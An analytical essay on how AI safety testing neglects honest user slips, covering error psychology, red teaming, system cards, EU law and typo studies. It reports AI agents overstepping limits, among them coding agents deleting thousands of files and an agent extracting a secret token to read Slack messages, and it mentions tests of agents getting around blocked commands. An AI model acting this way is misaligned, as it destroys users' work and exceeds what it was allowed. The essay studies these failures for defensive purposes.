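# Testing AI systems for safety when honest users make slips

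## Human slips and how AI systems are tested for safety

Testing an AI system for safety means running it on chosen inputs to find out whether, and under what conditions, it does harm. Much of this testing now concerns language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce new text in reply to an input called a prompt. The prompt includes the user's typed request and any instructions, documents or images that come with it. A language model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, so that its output can run commands, edit files or click through a web page. An agent's wrong output can therefore do harm directly, whereas a wrong answer in a chat window usually does harm only once a person acts on it.

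Testers often use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to give different systems the same test. They also use red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail, usually while playing a hostile user. Much red teaming looks for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Red teamers also test for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read for a user, hoping the model will follow them as if the user had given them.

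Jailbreaks and prompt injections come from people who want the system to misbehave. People also get bad results from machines accidentally, by typing the wrong figure or forgetting an attachment. This is commonly called "user error", a term that covers several kinds of errors that psychologists have good reason to distinguish.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The standard account of slips comes from the American psychologist Donald Norman. His *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) defines a slip as the performance of an action that was not what the person intended, and examines roughly 1,000 recorded incidents to find where errors arise between intention and action. Norman's theory is that a skilled person decides only on the action as a whole, such as driving home, and carries out the learned parts largely automatically. This saves attention but can also trigger the wrong routine.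 For example, a driver who means to stop at the fish shop, on a road that is almost the road home, arrives home without fish. Norman called this a capture error, in which a strong habit takes over a similar but less practised action. Similarly, a user who has ended every request to an AI system for months with "and send it to the team" could easily type the same words under a draft that nobody else should see.

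Many of Norman's examples involved computers. One experimental text editor had separate modes for entering text and giving commands. A writer trying to insert the word "edit" typed it correctly, but without realizing that the editor was in command mode, and so erased the entire manuscript and then lost the means of undoing the damage.

Norman's scheme also covers forgetting. People forget what they intended partway through an action, skip a step, or think of doing something and carry on as though they had done it. One computer user thought of typing the character that cancels a line but never typed it, and realized this only when the error message appeared. Norman left out errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems.

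In the 1990 book *Human Error*, the British psychologist James Reason distinguished slips, lapses and mistakes. In Reason's definitions, which University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces, slips and lapses are failures in the "execution and/or storage" of a sequence of actions, whether or not the plan was good. A slip is a failure of execution, and a lapse is a failure of memory. A mistake occurs when a person does exactly what they planned but the plan is wrong. Reason argued, in a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation reprints, that mistakes are much harder to detect because it is not always obvious what a good plan would have looked like. The book also treats violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule or a safe practice, mostly by people who wish no harm.

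Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant with access to email to send a contract to a client. If the worker means to write to one Anna in the address book but picks the other, that is a slip. If the worker forgets to attach the revised contract, so the assistant sends last month's version from the thread, that is a lapse. If the worker sends the intended document to the intended person but wrongly believes that the client has agreed to the price, that is a mistake. If the worker knows that company rules require a lawyer to read every contract first but skips this step because the deadline is an hour away, that is a violation.

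From here on, "slip" also covers lapses, which is close to Norman's usage. The two differ in what happens in the user's mind, and the input a system receives often doesn't show which one occurred. Separating slips from mistakes is still useful in testing. A user who slips meant to do something else, so a tester can compare what the system did with what the user wanted. With a mistake, the plan itself is bad, and a system that carries it out faithfully has done what the user asked.

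In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of the later book *The Human Contribution*, Reason also claimed that errors take recurrent forms rather than occurring at random, and that certain situations lead one person after another into error. Interruptions, for instance, make people lose their place and skip or repeat a step. Reason expected omissions to be the most common type of error, since people can omit an action at any stage, whether they are planning it, holding it in memory, carrying it out or checking it. If errors do recur in this way, a tester can hope to assemble a realistic set of slips, and an engineer can hope to estimate a human error probability (errors of a given kind divided by the opportunities to make them).

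The other claim is that the harm a slip causes depends mostly on the circumstances and hardly at all on the psychology. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but at Chernobyl in 1986 an operator's slip with a control was one of the events necessary for the explosion, although it could not have caused the explosion alone. Similarly, a user who types the wrong folder name gets a useless answer from a chatbot but may lose the folder if the system is an agent with permission to delete files. Researchers will therefore learn little about risk from studying slips unless they also consider what the system can do.

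### Visible errors and plausible wrong inputs

Psychologists sort errors by what happened in the person. Someone testing an AI system also needs to sort them by the input the system receives. It is useful to distinguish visible errors, which a reader can recognise from the input alone, from plausible wrong inputs, which are well formed but not what the user meant.

Suppose a nurse asks an assistant about "metfromin". No drug has that name, but swapping two letters gives metformin, a very common diabetes medicine. The text shows that something went wrong and contains most of what a model needs to correct it. Suppose instead that a doctor means 0.5 milligrams and writes 5, which is Reason's own example of a slip. If the drug is haloperidol, an antipsychotic, an adult with psychosis may well receive 5 mg, while 0.5 mg is an ordinary starting dose for a frail old person with delirium. Nothing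 in "haloperidol 5 mg" reveals the slip, because 5 mg is a normal dose for many patients.

A little arithmetic shows why a cleverer model does not solve this by reading the same words harder. The odds that a doctor who wrote 5 meant 0.5 are:

(how common 0.5 mg is, relative to 5 mg) × (chance of writing 5 when meaning 0.5 ÷ chance of writing 5 when meaning 5)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in a thousand doctors who mean 0.5 writes 5, and that the two doses are equally common. The odds that an order for 5 is a slip are then about one to a thousand. A system that accepts such orders as written is nearly always right, and one that queried them all would interrupt about a thousand correct orders for each slip it caught. If the conversation also mentions that the patient is 84 and has delirium, and the smaller dose is a hundred times as common for such patients, the odds rise to about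 one to ten. This 9% probability of a slip justifies a question. For "metfromin" the calculation is trivial, because no drug has that name.

So a plausible wrong input calls for context, a question, or both. Norman's analysis of how people catch their own slips also suggests this. To detect a slip, a person has to compare what they did with what they meant to do and find a discrepancy. A misspelling can be seen in the text itself, but a wrong dose conflicts with an intention that only the user knows. Another person can help the speaker notice such a slip. In one conversation Norman recorded, a speaker remarked that the two of them were no longer very good at badminton. The listener asked "What?" and the speaker said "badminton" again. The speaker noticed having meant table tennis only when the listener repeated the word as a question. An assistant that repeats the dose back before acting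 on it gives the user the same chance to notice, though the speaker in Norman's example needed two prompts.

The type of slip does not determine whether the error is visible. Swapping two letters usually produces a visible error, but a slightly worse misspelling of hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, can produce hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and the input is then plausible but wrong. An omission is visible when a user writes "See the attached file" and attaches nothing, but not when they leave out a sentence about an allergy. Norman observed that failures to act are generally harder to detect than wrong actions, since if the person has also forgotten the intention, there is little left to reveal the error to anyone.

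### Cases at the edge of the definition

Some users leave out a fact because they don't know it matters. For example, a person with kidney disease may ask which painkiller to take for a bad back without mentioning the disease, unaware that some common painkillers can damage the kidneys further. This is not a slip, because the person typed everything they meant to. It resembles Reason's example of a junior doctor who fails to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease because the doctor does not know that such patients need a different dose, which Reason classed as a knowledge-based mistake. If the person with kidney disease knew the fact mattered but forgot to include it, the omission is a lapse and counts as a slip. The two prompts may be identical, so one test case can serve for both, but anyone estimating how often slips occur has to separate them by some other means, such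 as asking users afterwards. The remedies overlap only partly, because a reminder to "include anything relevant" may help the person who forgot but does little for the person who doesn't know what is relevant.

A request can be ambiguous even when the user hasn't made a slip. "Move my meeting with Sam to Thursday" is ambiguous if the calendar lists two people named Sam. This is an underspecified request, meaning one that leaves out something the system needs. The user may still know exactly which meeting they mean. In what Norman called description errors, by contrast, the person's own plan is too vague to guide their action, as when someone puts the lid of the sugar bowl on the coffee cup. An underspecified request involves a slip only if the user meant to include the missing detail, such as Sam's surname, and didn't. Ordinary speech leaves much to context, so treating every ambiguity as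 a slip would make the category too broad to be useful.

An attacker may scatter typing errors through a prompt to get it past a safety filter. The text looks like the work of a careless typist, but the errors are deliberate and therefore not slips. They may still exploit the same weakness in the model as accidental errors do, so results from one kind of test can be informative about the other. Failure rates will not carry over, though, because an attacker can try hundreds of variants and keep the one that works, while an honest user makes whatever typing errors happen to occur.

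The remaining category is agents that go wrong when the user has asked for the right thing. Two cases from the autumn of 2026, both involving Anthropic's Claude, drew wide attention, and either could easily be attributed to user error.

In September a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted about 48,000 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, the developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 Windows directory junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. Its log recorded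 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were in the old mirror and 48,218, by the developer's calculation, were in the live project. The local version history was also damaged, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server.

The evidence is thin, because TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* took the story from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. But if the account is accurate, the request contained no slip. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that the developer had told the agent to modify only the copy and not to touch the original. The lack of a remote copy might have been a lapse, if the developer meant to make one and forgot, or it might have been a decision. Either way, it affected the chance of undoing the damage but did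 not cause the deletion.

In the November case, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from Claude admitting that it had accidentally deleted the current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes. According to Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), Claude had found one wrong page reference and had not finished the corrections. Baude recovered everything through Dropbox.

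Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes Claude as blaming the loss on "my own carelessness". This is weak evidence about the cause, since a language model can easily produce an apology that fits the conversation. Cross points out that neither the model version nor the way it reached Baude's files is public, so the cause could have been a misread instruction, a fault in the file tools or overly broad permissions. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) reports that when people online asked what the instruction had been, Baude answered that it was simply to update the page numbers in old class notes. Giving an agent access to a folder that also holds the current syllabus may have been unwise, but if Baude meant to grant that access, it was at most a mistake, not a slip. The loss would count as a slip-induced failure if Baude had, for example, selected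 the wrong folder, but nothing in the published accounts suggests this.

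## The argument that safety testing neglects honest slips

The argument for giving slips more weight in safety testing has four premises. Several authors have defended individual premises, but nobody seems to have set out the whole argument.

1. Safety testing concentrates on hostile inputs.
2. Honest users slip far more often than attackers attack.
3. Some slips lead to serious harm.
4. A system that passes tests against attackers may still handle slips badly.

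If all four claims hold, a developer who tests mainly against attackers knows little about a common source of harm. Tests against attackers may still be worthwhile. The four claims are not equally well supported. The claim that attack tests can't replace slip tests is nearly a matter of logic. The claim that slips outnumber attacks rests mostly on common sense, and the claim about hostile inputs needs rewording before it is true.

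### What developers test

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) trace AI red teaming back to military war games, in which one team played the enemy to expose weaknesses in a plan, and later to simulated break-ins at computer networks. They argue that this history led the field to see harm as something hostile people impose, and that testers still usually imagine a threat as a malicious actor or an unexpected query. They interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets and concluded that the practitioners' idea of risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user.

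This is close to the premise about hostile inputs, but the examples are mostly racial stereotypes, marginalized dialects and cultures that English-language datasets leave out. A developer could address all of these and still never test how the system responds when a user mistypes a folder name.

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the data company Scale AI, also observes that much red-teaming research consists of jailbreaking. But it objects that the attacks are unrealistic. It calls for research on what real attackers would do to real products, which would mean better-chosen attacks but not necessarily fewer of them.

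Claims about what a whole field does are hard to check, but a reader can count the tests in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and how it was tested for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests under 21 headings in its sections on model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations and alignment. The table sorts these tests by the kind of input the model received.

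| Input | Headings | What OpenAI or its partners tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile or forbidden: someone asks for disallowed help, or plants instructions for the model to find | 7 | Challenging prompts based on real use; harmful requests to agents; disallowed requests with images; fixed jailbreaks; multi-turn jailbreaks; prompt injection; a message board with planted instructions |
| Users at particular risk | 2 | Users under 18; long mental health conversations with simulated users |
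| A legitimate task or question | 12 | Health questions; factual errors that users had flagged; blocked commands; access warnings; hard hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut; honest reporting of coding work; a broken search tool; office tasks with ambiguous instructions; seeking out other agents; replayed coding tasks; outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research |

The sorting involves some judgement. For example, the challenging prompts come with a check that the model doesn't refuse harmless requests, and the under-18 tests include some adversarial examples. The count also leaves out OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting security flaws, and its tests of whether monitors catch a model instructed to misbehave. Including them would shift the balance towards hostile use. The number of headings is also a poor measure of effort,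 since some may represent far more work than others.

Even so, more than half of the headings in OpenAI's card start from a legitimate task, which contradicts the simple claim that safety tests leave out honest users. In those tests, OpenAI mostly varies the obstacle or temptation the model faces. In one, testers check whether an agent tries to get around a block after a second model has stopped a command as unsafe. In another, they check whether the model admits that its search tool doesn't work. The scoring assumes that users meant what they asked for. The gap is therefore narrower than critics of red teaming suggest, and consists mainly in how seldom testers deliberately include honest users who have just made an error.

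Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 offers similar evidence, though its executive summary allows only a rough comparison. The summary's paragraph on the safety of agents covers malicious requests, a simulated covert influence campaign and prompt injection. It also covers benign security tasks, which check that a model that refuses the malicious ones is not simply refusing everything. Likewise, Anthropic reports that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". A test of over-refusal uses an honest user to find out whether the system is too cautious, whereas a test of slips would often use one to find out whether it is cautious enough.

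### Tests that already make room for honest users

The strongest evidence against the premise comes from Microsoft. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's red team models a failure. The scheme has five parts: the system, the actor whom the team imitates, the tactics and techniques, the weakness that makes the failure possible, and the impact. It "does not assume adversarial intent", and the team imitates both attackers, such as scammers, and benign users, such as typical chatbot users, who run into failures unintentionally.

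A slip fits most of this scheme easily. In the earlier example of the two Annas, the system is an email assistant, the actor is an office worker, the weakness is that nothing checks an unusual recipient, and the impact is that a stranger reads a confidential contract. Tactics and techniques are harder to fill in. Microsoft's team maps these, where it can, to MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of ways to attack computer networks and AI systems. A tester who wants to imitate a scammer can look up what scammers do, but the catalogues don't offer similar help to one who wants to imitate a tired accountant. The scheme allows for a benign actor but doesn't list the slips such an actor might make.

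Other red-teaming guidance also allows, in principle, for testing with honest users. Wang and colleagues advise that when a developer builds a model into office software, some testers should act as benign office workers while others play an intruder who has logged in. The 2024 survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, ends with a list of questions for planning a red-teaming exercise, which includes a spelling error that makes a model behave unpredictably as an example of a vulnerability. But another question on the list is whether the testers' resources realistically mirror those of "the adversary", which has no obvious answer when the person is a poor speller. The survey also found that testers with limited time sometimes kept returning to one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. Cases chosen this way are a poor basis for estimating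 how people fail in ordinary use.

Developers also test agents for accidental damage. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplace applications for email, messaging, project management and sales, using tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, caused some unintended harm in 18.8% of cases and took a destructive action in 2.9%. Astra's rates were 3.4% and 0.0%.

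This is the closest thing in the card to a slip test, and the improvement is large. However, an agent can notice that an instruction is ambiguous, and when a user means one project but clearly names another, there may be no ambiguity to notice. A report of zero failures should also give the number of trials, because zero failures in *n* independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For example, 300 runs without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

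OpenAI's replay of real coding work could contain actual slips by users. The company took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, removed the final turn of each conversation and had Astra write a new one. An automated monitor then checked for misbehaviour. It flagged none of Astra's turns at the highest level of severity and 34 (0.063%) at the second-highest, which OpenAI defines as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

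Employees mistype and forget things, so the 54,218 tasks presumably included slips at roughly the natural rate. But the monitor checked for cases where the agent went beyond its instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra extracted a secret access token and used it to read Slack messages. If an employee had named the wrong file and the agent had overwritten it as instructed, the monitor probably would not have flagged it.

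ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme the US standards institute NIST launched in 2024, comes closer to ordinary use. It tests applications at three levels: checks of what the model can do, red teaming, and field tests in which people use the application much as they would in daily life. One pilot scenario was a meal planner, which is a good place to look for slips because a user who forgets to mention a nut allergy could get a dangerous recipe. Field tests let slips happen at their own rate, which a red team cannot do. But a session log holds only what the user typed, so testers can't count the slips unless they also find out what each user meant.

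### What the EU AI Act requires

European law already covers slips to some extent. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to identify the foreseeable risks of using the system as intended and to evaluate the risks under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, so it need not be malicious. Providers therefore have to consider both the clerk who enters the wrong income in a loan system, which is a foreseeable risk of intended use, and the clerk who opens the wrong tool and runs an application through it, which is foreseeable misuse.

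Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those arising from interaction with people or other systems. A separate paragraph covers resistance to attackers. Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which suits estimating how often people err. Neither article lists the slips to test or sets an acceptable failure rate.

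These duties don't apply to every chatbot. Article 55 specifically requires adversarial testing for the most powerful general-purpose models, but it has no matching phrase about user error. In the 2024 text, the high-risk rules start on 2 August 2026 for most systems and a year later for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. These dates may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

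### Whether slips outnumber attacks

Almost everyone who types makes typing errors, while few people ever try to jailbreak a chatbot. It seems obvious that slips are far more common than attacks, but it is hard to measure and compare their rates.

System cards give little information about how often each kind of prompt arrives. OpenAI warns several times that the error rates on its difficult test sets don't represent average traffic. Even if they did, they would measure how often the model fails on a given kind of prompt, not how often users send such prompts. For example, a developer could know that a model resists 99% of jailbreak attempts without knowing how many it receives.

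The ratio of slips to attacks also depends a lot on what counts as a slip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 10,000 requests 1,000 contain a spelling error, 10 contain a plausible wrong input and 10 are attacks. Slips then outnumber attacks by about a hundred to one. But if most of the spelling errors are harmless and only plausible wrong inputs are counted, there are as many slips as attacks. A high rate of typing errors is therefore not enough to show how dangerous slips are.

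It is also hard to choose a unit for comparing how often attacks and slips occur. One attacker with a script can send thousands of attempts in an hour, so counting requests will give a very different result from counting people. Prompt injections don't come from the user, and are most naturally counted per web page or email that the agent reads. Logs will also tend to undercount the slips that are hardest to catch, because a filter that catches a jailbreak can log it, but a plausible wrong input looks like any other request.

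The argument can hold despite this uncertainty if the expected damage from harmful slips is enough to justify a tester's time. The expected damage depends on how bad the damage is as well as how often people slip, so slips don't have to be "far more common" to be worth testing for.

### Whether slips do serious harm

The premise that some slips lead to serious harm is well supported for machines in general, as Chernobyl shows. There is less evidence for AI systems, since neither of the two file deletions of autumn 2026 seems to have begun with a slip by the user.

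Those cases are still evidence of how quickly an agent with access to files can destroy a lot of work, and a deletion that starts with the wrong folder name would go just as fast. There is also experimental evidence. The AutoElicit project searched for harmless-looking instructions that lead agents to do damage, and an Oxford study examined what goes wrong when members of the public describe medical symptoms to a chatbot. The premise is therefore well supported in its modest form, that some slips lead to serious harm, but a handful of memorable cases can't establish how much harm slips cause in total.

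### Why attack tests cannot stand in for slip tests

Suppose an office worker has two folders, Invoices_2024 and Invoices_2025, and wants an agent to delete the older one but types "2025" by accident. The agent refuses every harmful request and ignores every planted instruction. It still deletes Invoices_2025 at once, because people are allowed to delete their own invoices and no policy forbids helping them. The loss may be serious, and no test of jailbreaks or prompt injection would have predicted it.

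Jailbreak tests and slip tests measure different losses. A jailbreak test checks whether the system produced something forbidden in response to a request, while a slip test measures how far the result was from what the user meant and how much harm the difference did. Suppose two workers type the same request to delete files, and the system deletes the same files for both. One meant the request and now has a tidy disk, but the other made a slip and has lost the current year's invoices. Any score based only on the request and the system's response would be the same in both cases. A tester therefore can't measure failures caused by slips from a transcript alone, and has to write the user's intention into the test case or ask real users for it afterwards.

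Doing well on one kind of test doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. An agent could do well on the invoices because it asks a sensible question before every deletion, yet fail red teaming badly because it explains how to make nerve gas to anyone who asks. Real models may well be either good at both or bad at both, since general competence helps with each, but a developer has to run both kinds of test to find out.

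The two kinds of test also need different statistics. An attacker can try again, so a model passes OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attempts. Similarly, the security company Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of 15 prompt injections would succeed against Astra. OpenAI reports this as 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^15. Assuming the scenarios were equally difficult, 8.5% corresponds to about 0.6% per attempt and 27.0% to about 2.1%.

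Honest users don't try 15 variants of a slip to find the most damaging one, so the useful figure for slips is an average, weighted by how often people make each slip. A phrase that breaks the system matters very little to honest users if hardly anybody would type it by accident, even though it matters a great deal to an attacker. A 1% chance of mishandling a slip that thousands of people make every day deserves attention even if no attacker could exploit it. Red teaming is designed to find the worst input, not to estimate such averages.

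### Where the defences overlap

Even when attacks and honest slips are tested separately, some protections work against both because they limit the damage whatever its cause. An agent without permission to delete invoices can't delete them by accident or be tricked into deleting them. Backups, an undo function and a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system where errors do no lasting harm) help for the same reason.

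Asking the user for confirmation helps in some cases. OpenAI gives its agents a policy listing the actions that need the user's approval first, such as purchases and certain messages. In the workplace tests, this policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. A confirmation request shows the user what is about to happen, so a user who reads it can stop a slip or a prompt injection. It doesn't prevent a jailbreak, because a hostile user will approve the action.

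Other defences do nothing for slips, or could make them worse. Wang and colleagues want red-teaming research to take account of protections around the model, such as detecting and banning malicious users. Those measures would not catch a person who types the wrong date, because that person has a valid account, a clean record and every right to make the request. Training against prompt injection teaches a model to distrust instructions from web pages and emails and to stick to what the user asked, which in the case of a slip is the bad instruction.

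When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3 family of models, they noticed that the larger models were generally better at following users' instructions, which made them more helpful but may also have made them easier to jailbreak. Following instructions more closely could also make a model carry out a user's slip more exactly. This conjecture would be easy to test by giving several models of increasing size the same plausible wrong inputs and recording how often each one acts, asks or declines.

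### Three objections

One objection is that the worst harms come from malice, which is probably true of the most extreme ones. OpenAI rates Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A user is unlikely to make it do this by mistyping. If a developer could run only one kind of test on such a model, it should test for deliberate misuse.

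But developers can test for both malice and slips, and slip tests can be easy to create. A tester can take an existing agent task, change one word of the request, and score the result against the original intention. Malice and slips can also combine to cause harm. A prompt injection may succeed because a user absent-mindedly approves the action it proposes, and a user who pastes a password into the wrong document makes it easier to steal. Comparing the total expected harm requires estimates of frequency, severity and recovery, not just the severity of the worst case.

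Another objection is that better models will remove the problem. Astra's much lower rate of harmful outcomes in the workplace tests supports this, and further progress on visible errors seems likely.

Plausible wrong inputs are harder to catch. A better model will be better at judging when the context justifies a question, but greater ability doesn't help if the context gives no sign of a mistake, as with the bare haloperidol order. As models improve and people trust them more, people also give them more tasks and wider permissions, and check their work less. If the failure rate falls to a fifth while people delegate ten times as many tasks, the number of failures doubles. It is unknown whether use will grow that much faster than reliability, so better models are not yet a reason to stop measuring failures.

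The remaining objection is that slips are a matter of product quality, not safety. That is true of most slips. If a typing error leads to a duller poem or a wrong restaurant booking, calling it a safety failure would make the term meaningless. But the boundary should depend on the harm, not on whether the user made a mistake. An overdose caused by a misplaced decimal point is as dangerous as any other. Regulators of medical devices have long treated errors in use as a safety matter, and the EU AI Act treats foreseeable misuse as a source of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. OpenAI reports destructive actions and unauthorized transactions in the alignment section of its system card, next to deception.

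The label given to a failure can decide which team looks for it. Microsoft's red team sorts impacts into security, which covers harms such as stolen or manipulated data, and safety, which it uses to mean illegal and harmful content. An agent that deletes the wrong folder at its owner's request has produced no harmful content, and nobody has attacked anything. A team that plans its tests from those two categories could easily miss this case, even though Microsoft's scheme allows for a benign actor.

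## Typing errors and what they do to a model's answers

Typing errors are easier to measure than most slips because, in a copying test, the experimenter chooses the sentence and so knows what the participant meant to type. Any difference between that sentence and what the participant types is an error.

### How often people mistype

In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), 168,960 visitors to a typing-test website copied 15 English sentences each, nearly all using computer keyboards. On average, 1.17% of characters in the finished sentences were wrong, missing or extra. Participants had already corrected many other errors, since 6.3% of their keypresses were backspaces or deletes. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) reports the same test with 37,370 people on mobile devices, who left 2.34% of characters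 wrong. Autocorrection made little difference to this figure.

Both groups had chosen to take a typing test, and most were young. Age may not matter much, because a subsample of 1,475 Americans whom Palin and colleagues matched to the US population left 2.25% wrong. Copying may matter more, because people who write to a chatbot compose their own text and may check it more or less carefully than a sentence they copy for a test.

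If errors were spread randomly across characters and each word took five keystrokes, about 6% of words typed on a computer and 11% of words typed on a phone would contain an error. The true percentages are probably lower, since one dropped word counts as several missing characters.

Developers also make typing errors in the prompts stored in their programs, which are sent to a model together with the user's input. For *PromptSet*, Pister, Paul and colleagues (2024) collected more than 61,000 of these prompts from open-source Python code and ran a spelling checker on the English ones. After they removed capitalised words and words with underscores, which were often names or code, 16,989 suspected errors remained. Two of the researchers checked 200 by hand and found that 33% to 40% were real, so the team estimated a typing error in about one prompt in eight. That figure is the average number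 of errors per prompt, and some prompts contain several, so the share with any error must be somewhat lower. But a developer's error is sent to the model every time the program uses that prompt, so it can affect many conversations, whereas a user's error affects only one.

In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that roughly 14% of health searches contain typing errors.

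None of these figures measures how often a typing error produces a plausible but wrong input. A copying test counts "teh" for "the" and "now" for "not" together, and a spelling checker misses "now" because it is a word.

### How small models cope with misspelt questions

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "paper" is usually one token, but the tokenizer breaks the misspelling "paoer" into fragments. The model may still infer the intended word from the fragments and the rest of the sentence.

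Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, tested how typing and dictation errors affect models' answers. Their program, HIVE, adds these errors to benchmark questions. They ran five open models on six benchmarks (three of arithmetic, one of Python programming and two of multiple-choice questions) and compared each answer with the same model's answer to the clean question. The models were small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

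| Typing error | Example | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong letter | "pazer" for "paper" | −5.9% |
| Neighbouring key instead of the right one | "paoer" for "paper" | −5.0% |
| Two letters swapped | "sehets" for "sheets" | −2.8% |
| Neighbouring key as well as the right one | "pasd" for "pad" | −2.1% |
| Letter doubled | "papper" for "paper" | −1.4% |
| Space missed | "aweek" for "a week" | −0.9% |

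These are relative changes, so a 5% loss would lower an accuracy of 60% to 57%. Random letters are a control, since people rarely make that error.

A single changed answer is weak evidence that a typing error caused the change. When Hu and colleagues ran the same questions twice without typing errors, 7.5% of answers flipped between right and wrong because the computation isn't perfectly repeatable. A tester needs many questions, and some repeat runs of the unaltered questions, to detect an effect of a few per cent.

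Hu and colleagues then varied the number of errors. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words contained an error, then fell. On one arithmetic benchmark, it dropped by 30 to 40 percentage points once every word contained an error. Several errors in one word reduced accuracy more than the same number spread across different words, because the surrounding words were no longer enough to compensate.

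The average computer user leaves errors in well under 12% of words, and the average phone user in close to 12%, by the rough conversion above. A quarter of the phone users in Palin and colleagues' study left more than 3.07% of characters wrong, or about 14% of words by the same conversion. So typing errors could noticeably affect a small model's answers to a minority of phone users.

Hu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the loss of the question's original tokens. Across 18 kinds of change, including the dictation errors, the share of original tokens that survived had a correlation of 0.79 with the change in accuracy, compared with only −0.28 for the share of new tokens. Extra text around a question therefore does little harm if the question itself stays intact.

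Broken tokens can't be the whole explanation, because swapping two letters usually breaks up a token just as replacing a letter does. When each kind of error changed 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered performance by 23.8 percentage points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by only 2.4. This is probably because swapping and doubling keep every letter of the original word, as in "sehets" for "sheets".

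One of the five models, Qwen3-8B, can run with or without a thinking budget, an allowance of text for working through a problem before answering. On 164 arithmetic questions, neighbouring-key errors lowered its accuracy by 6.8 percentage points without thinking and by 1.8 points, or about three questions, with thinking. Random letters lowered it by 7.3 points without thinking and had no measurable effect with thinking. This is one small model on one benchmark, but the strongest current assistants are far more capable and can also think before they answer. Hu and colleagues warn against treating the losses they measured as estimates for such assistants.

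### Whether artificial errors resemble real ones

A program that inserts typing errors can easily insert ones that nobody would make. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, therefore asked people to judge theirs. Their program, MulTypo, uses the keyboard layout of each language. It replaces a letter only with one on a neighbouring key and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. It is also more likely to put errors in long words, and towards the middle or end of a word.

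At least 15 people per language judged whether the errors in 30 sentences looked natural. Half the sentences had errors generated by MulTypo, and half had errors made without regard to keyboard layout. In English, the judges accepted an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences as natural, compared with 4.8 of the other 15. In Arabic, they slightly preferred the sentences without MulTypo's errors, but the difference was not significant. Judging whether errors look natural is a weaker test than comparing them with recorded typing, but it rules out the crudest simulations.

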